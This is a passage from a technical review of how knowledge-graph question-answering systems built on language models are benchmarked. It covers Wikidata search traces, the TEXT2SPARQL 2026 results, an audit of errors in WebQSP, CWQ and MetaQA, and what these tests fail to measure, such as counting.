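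Long searches are still difficult for newer models. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) built questions by replacing names with descriptions. For example, a question asking for the 1986 Formula One race held at Circuit de Monaco becomes one about a 1986 Formula One race at some street circuit for motor racing. After each replacement, a program checked that the graph still allowed exactly one answer and that every new condition was necessary. The scores on 100 questions, half of them multi-hop, were as follows.

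| Model and interface | Single-entity, of 50 | Multi-hop, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, direct tool calls | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, direct tool calls | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Python | 46 | 28 | 74 |

Both interfaces offer the same lookup functions. With direct calls, every result goes into the model's prompt, and a hub can return thousands of links. With Python, the model stores the results and prints only what it needs. Part of the gain may instead come from the two interfaces allowing different numbers of lookups.

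### The TEXT2SPARQL challenge

In the TEXT2SPARQL challenge, teams submit systems that turn ordinary questions into SPARQL queries. The 2026 edition had eight entries and used 50 questions on DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia, and 50 on the undocumented graph of a private company. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) describe their winning system in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* and give F1 scores for all eight entries. The top three scores are below.

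| System | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ARUQULA, first version | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GRASP | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

No other entry scored above 0.53 on any part. All three systems did better on the company's graph than on DBpedia, although no model could have known the company's graph from training. That graph has a small vocabulary of 13 entity types and 30 relations, which probably made the right names easier to find.

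SPARQL-LLM asks GPT-5.2 for a query without exploring the graph. The prompt includes similar questions with their queries, along with the relevant types and relations. For DBpedia, the examples included the 2025 challenge's test questions. For the company's graph, Smeros and colleagues also had a language model invent examples, and dropped those whose queries returned nothing. The entries used different language models, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from the examples rather than from GPT-5.2.

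### Wrong and outdated answers

Freebase closed in 2016, and an agent that searches it correctly can give an answer that is long out of date, such as naming Walter Mazzarri as manager of Inter Milan, which he left in 2014. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked how common such problems are. Two annotators independently reviewed over 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets and settled their disagreements by discussion.

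| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% | 42% to 62% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49% | 44% to 55% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% | 12% to 32% |

The average over all 16 datasets was 57%. The paper reports 25% for MetaQA in its text and 20% in its table, but the sample is too small for the difference to matter.

Some answers are wrong. WebQSP gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", and one CWQ question about a time zone has "Parliamentary system" among its answers. Other answers are out of date. WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala as Peru's president "now", though his term ended in 2016. Some questions, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", have no definite answer.

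How much an outdated answer matters depends on what the test is for. Humala is the right answer if a system must report what Freebase contains, but if the system may use its own knowledge, the test marks an up-to-date answer wrong. The audit combines both kinds of fault in one figure, which overstates the problem for a test of graph search but is fair for a test of factual knowledge.

This also helps explain how systems can score above 90% on WebQSP even though about half of the sampled items are faulty. The answer key comes from queries on Freebase, and a system that follows the same links will reproduce the same errors. Search-on-Graph-R1, trained on 2,707 WebQSP questions, may also have learned the annotators' habits. A score of 91.7% therefore measures agreement with the key, and a gap of a point or two between top systems is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one searches better.

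Some versions of these sets come with a ready-made subgraph for each question, which may also lack a path to any correct answer. *Less but Sufficient* reports that in one version of CWQ, the subgraph reaches no correct answer for 683 of 3,531 test questions, or 19.3%.

Newer question sets store a query with each question so that testers can recheck the answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generated 15,451 questions from Wikidata, kept the 10,787 whose query returned the intended answer, and found 289 correct in a sample of 300. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* describes a set that excludes any question that depends on a triple no longer in Wikidata. Testers can repeat this check with each new copy of the graph.

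### Evidence about retrieval, paths and counting

A score on a stored graph is most informative about retrieval when the tester runs the same model under several conditions. On the new Wikidata questions, GPT-4o answered 54.2% correctly from memory, 59.9% when it searched the graph with an older agent called Think-on-Graph, and 84.9% when the prompt contained exactly the triples needed. A second model accepted answers that differed only in wording. The 25-point gap between the last two conditions is due to imperfect search. The remaining 15 points combine misreadings, wrong answers in the key and marking errors. The search score alone would not separate these causes. It would also not test whether the model can find the entity that the question names, because most of these systems receive it with the question.

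These sets test whether a system can follow a chain that the question describes in words. They don't test whether it can find the shortest connection between two entities. A correct answer doesn't prove that the system followed the whole chain, since a shortcut can lead to the same entity.

These question sets test counting least. None of CWQ's four extensions requires a number as the answer. The usual score, Hits@1, checks only the top-ranked answer, so a system can name one of a director's twelve films and get full marks. Chenene and colleagues include counting questions, but they aimed for these and three other types together to make up only about a tenth of their multi-hop questions. A test of 50 would then contain one or two counting questions. If the model could use COUNT, even a larger set would test the database's counting rather than the model's. To find out whether the model itself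 can count, a tester can withhold that command, have the database return the matching rows, and compare the model's total with the number of rows.
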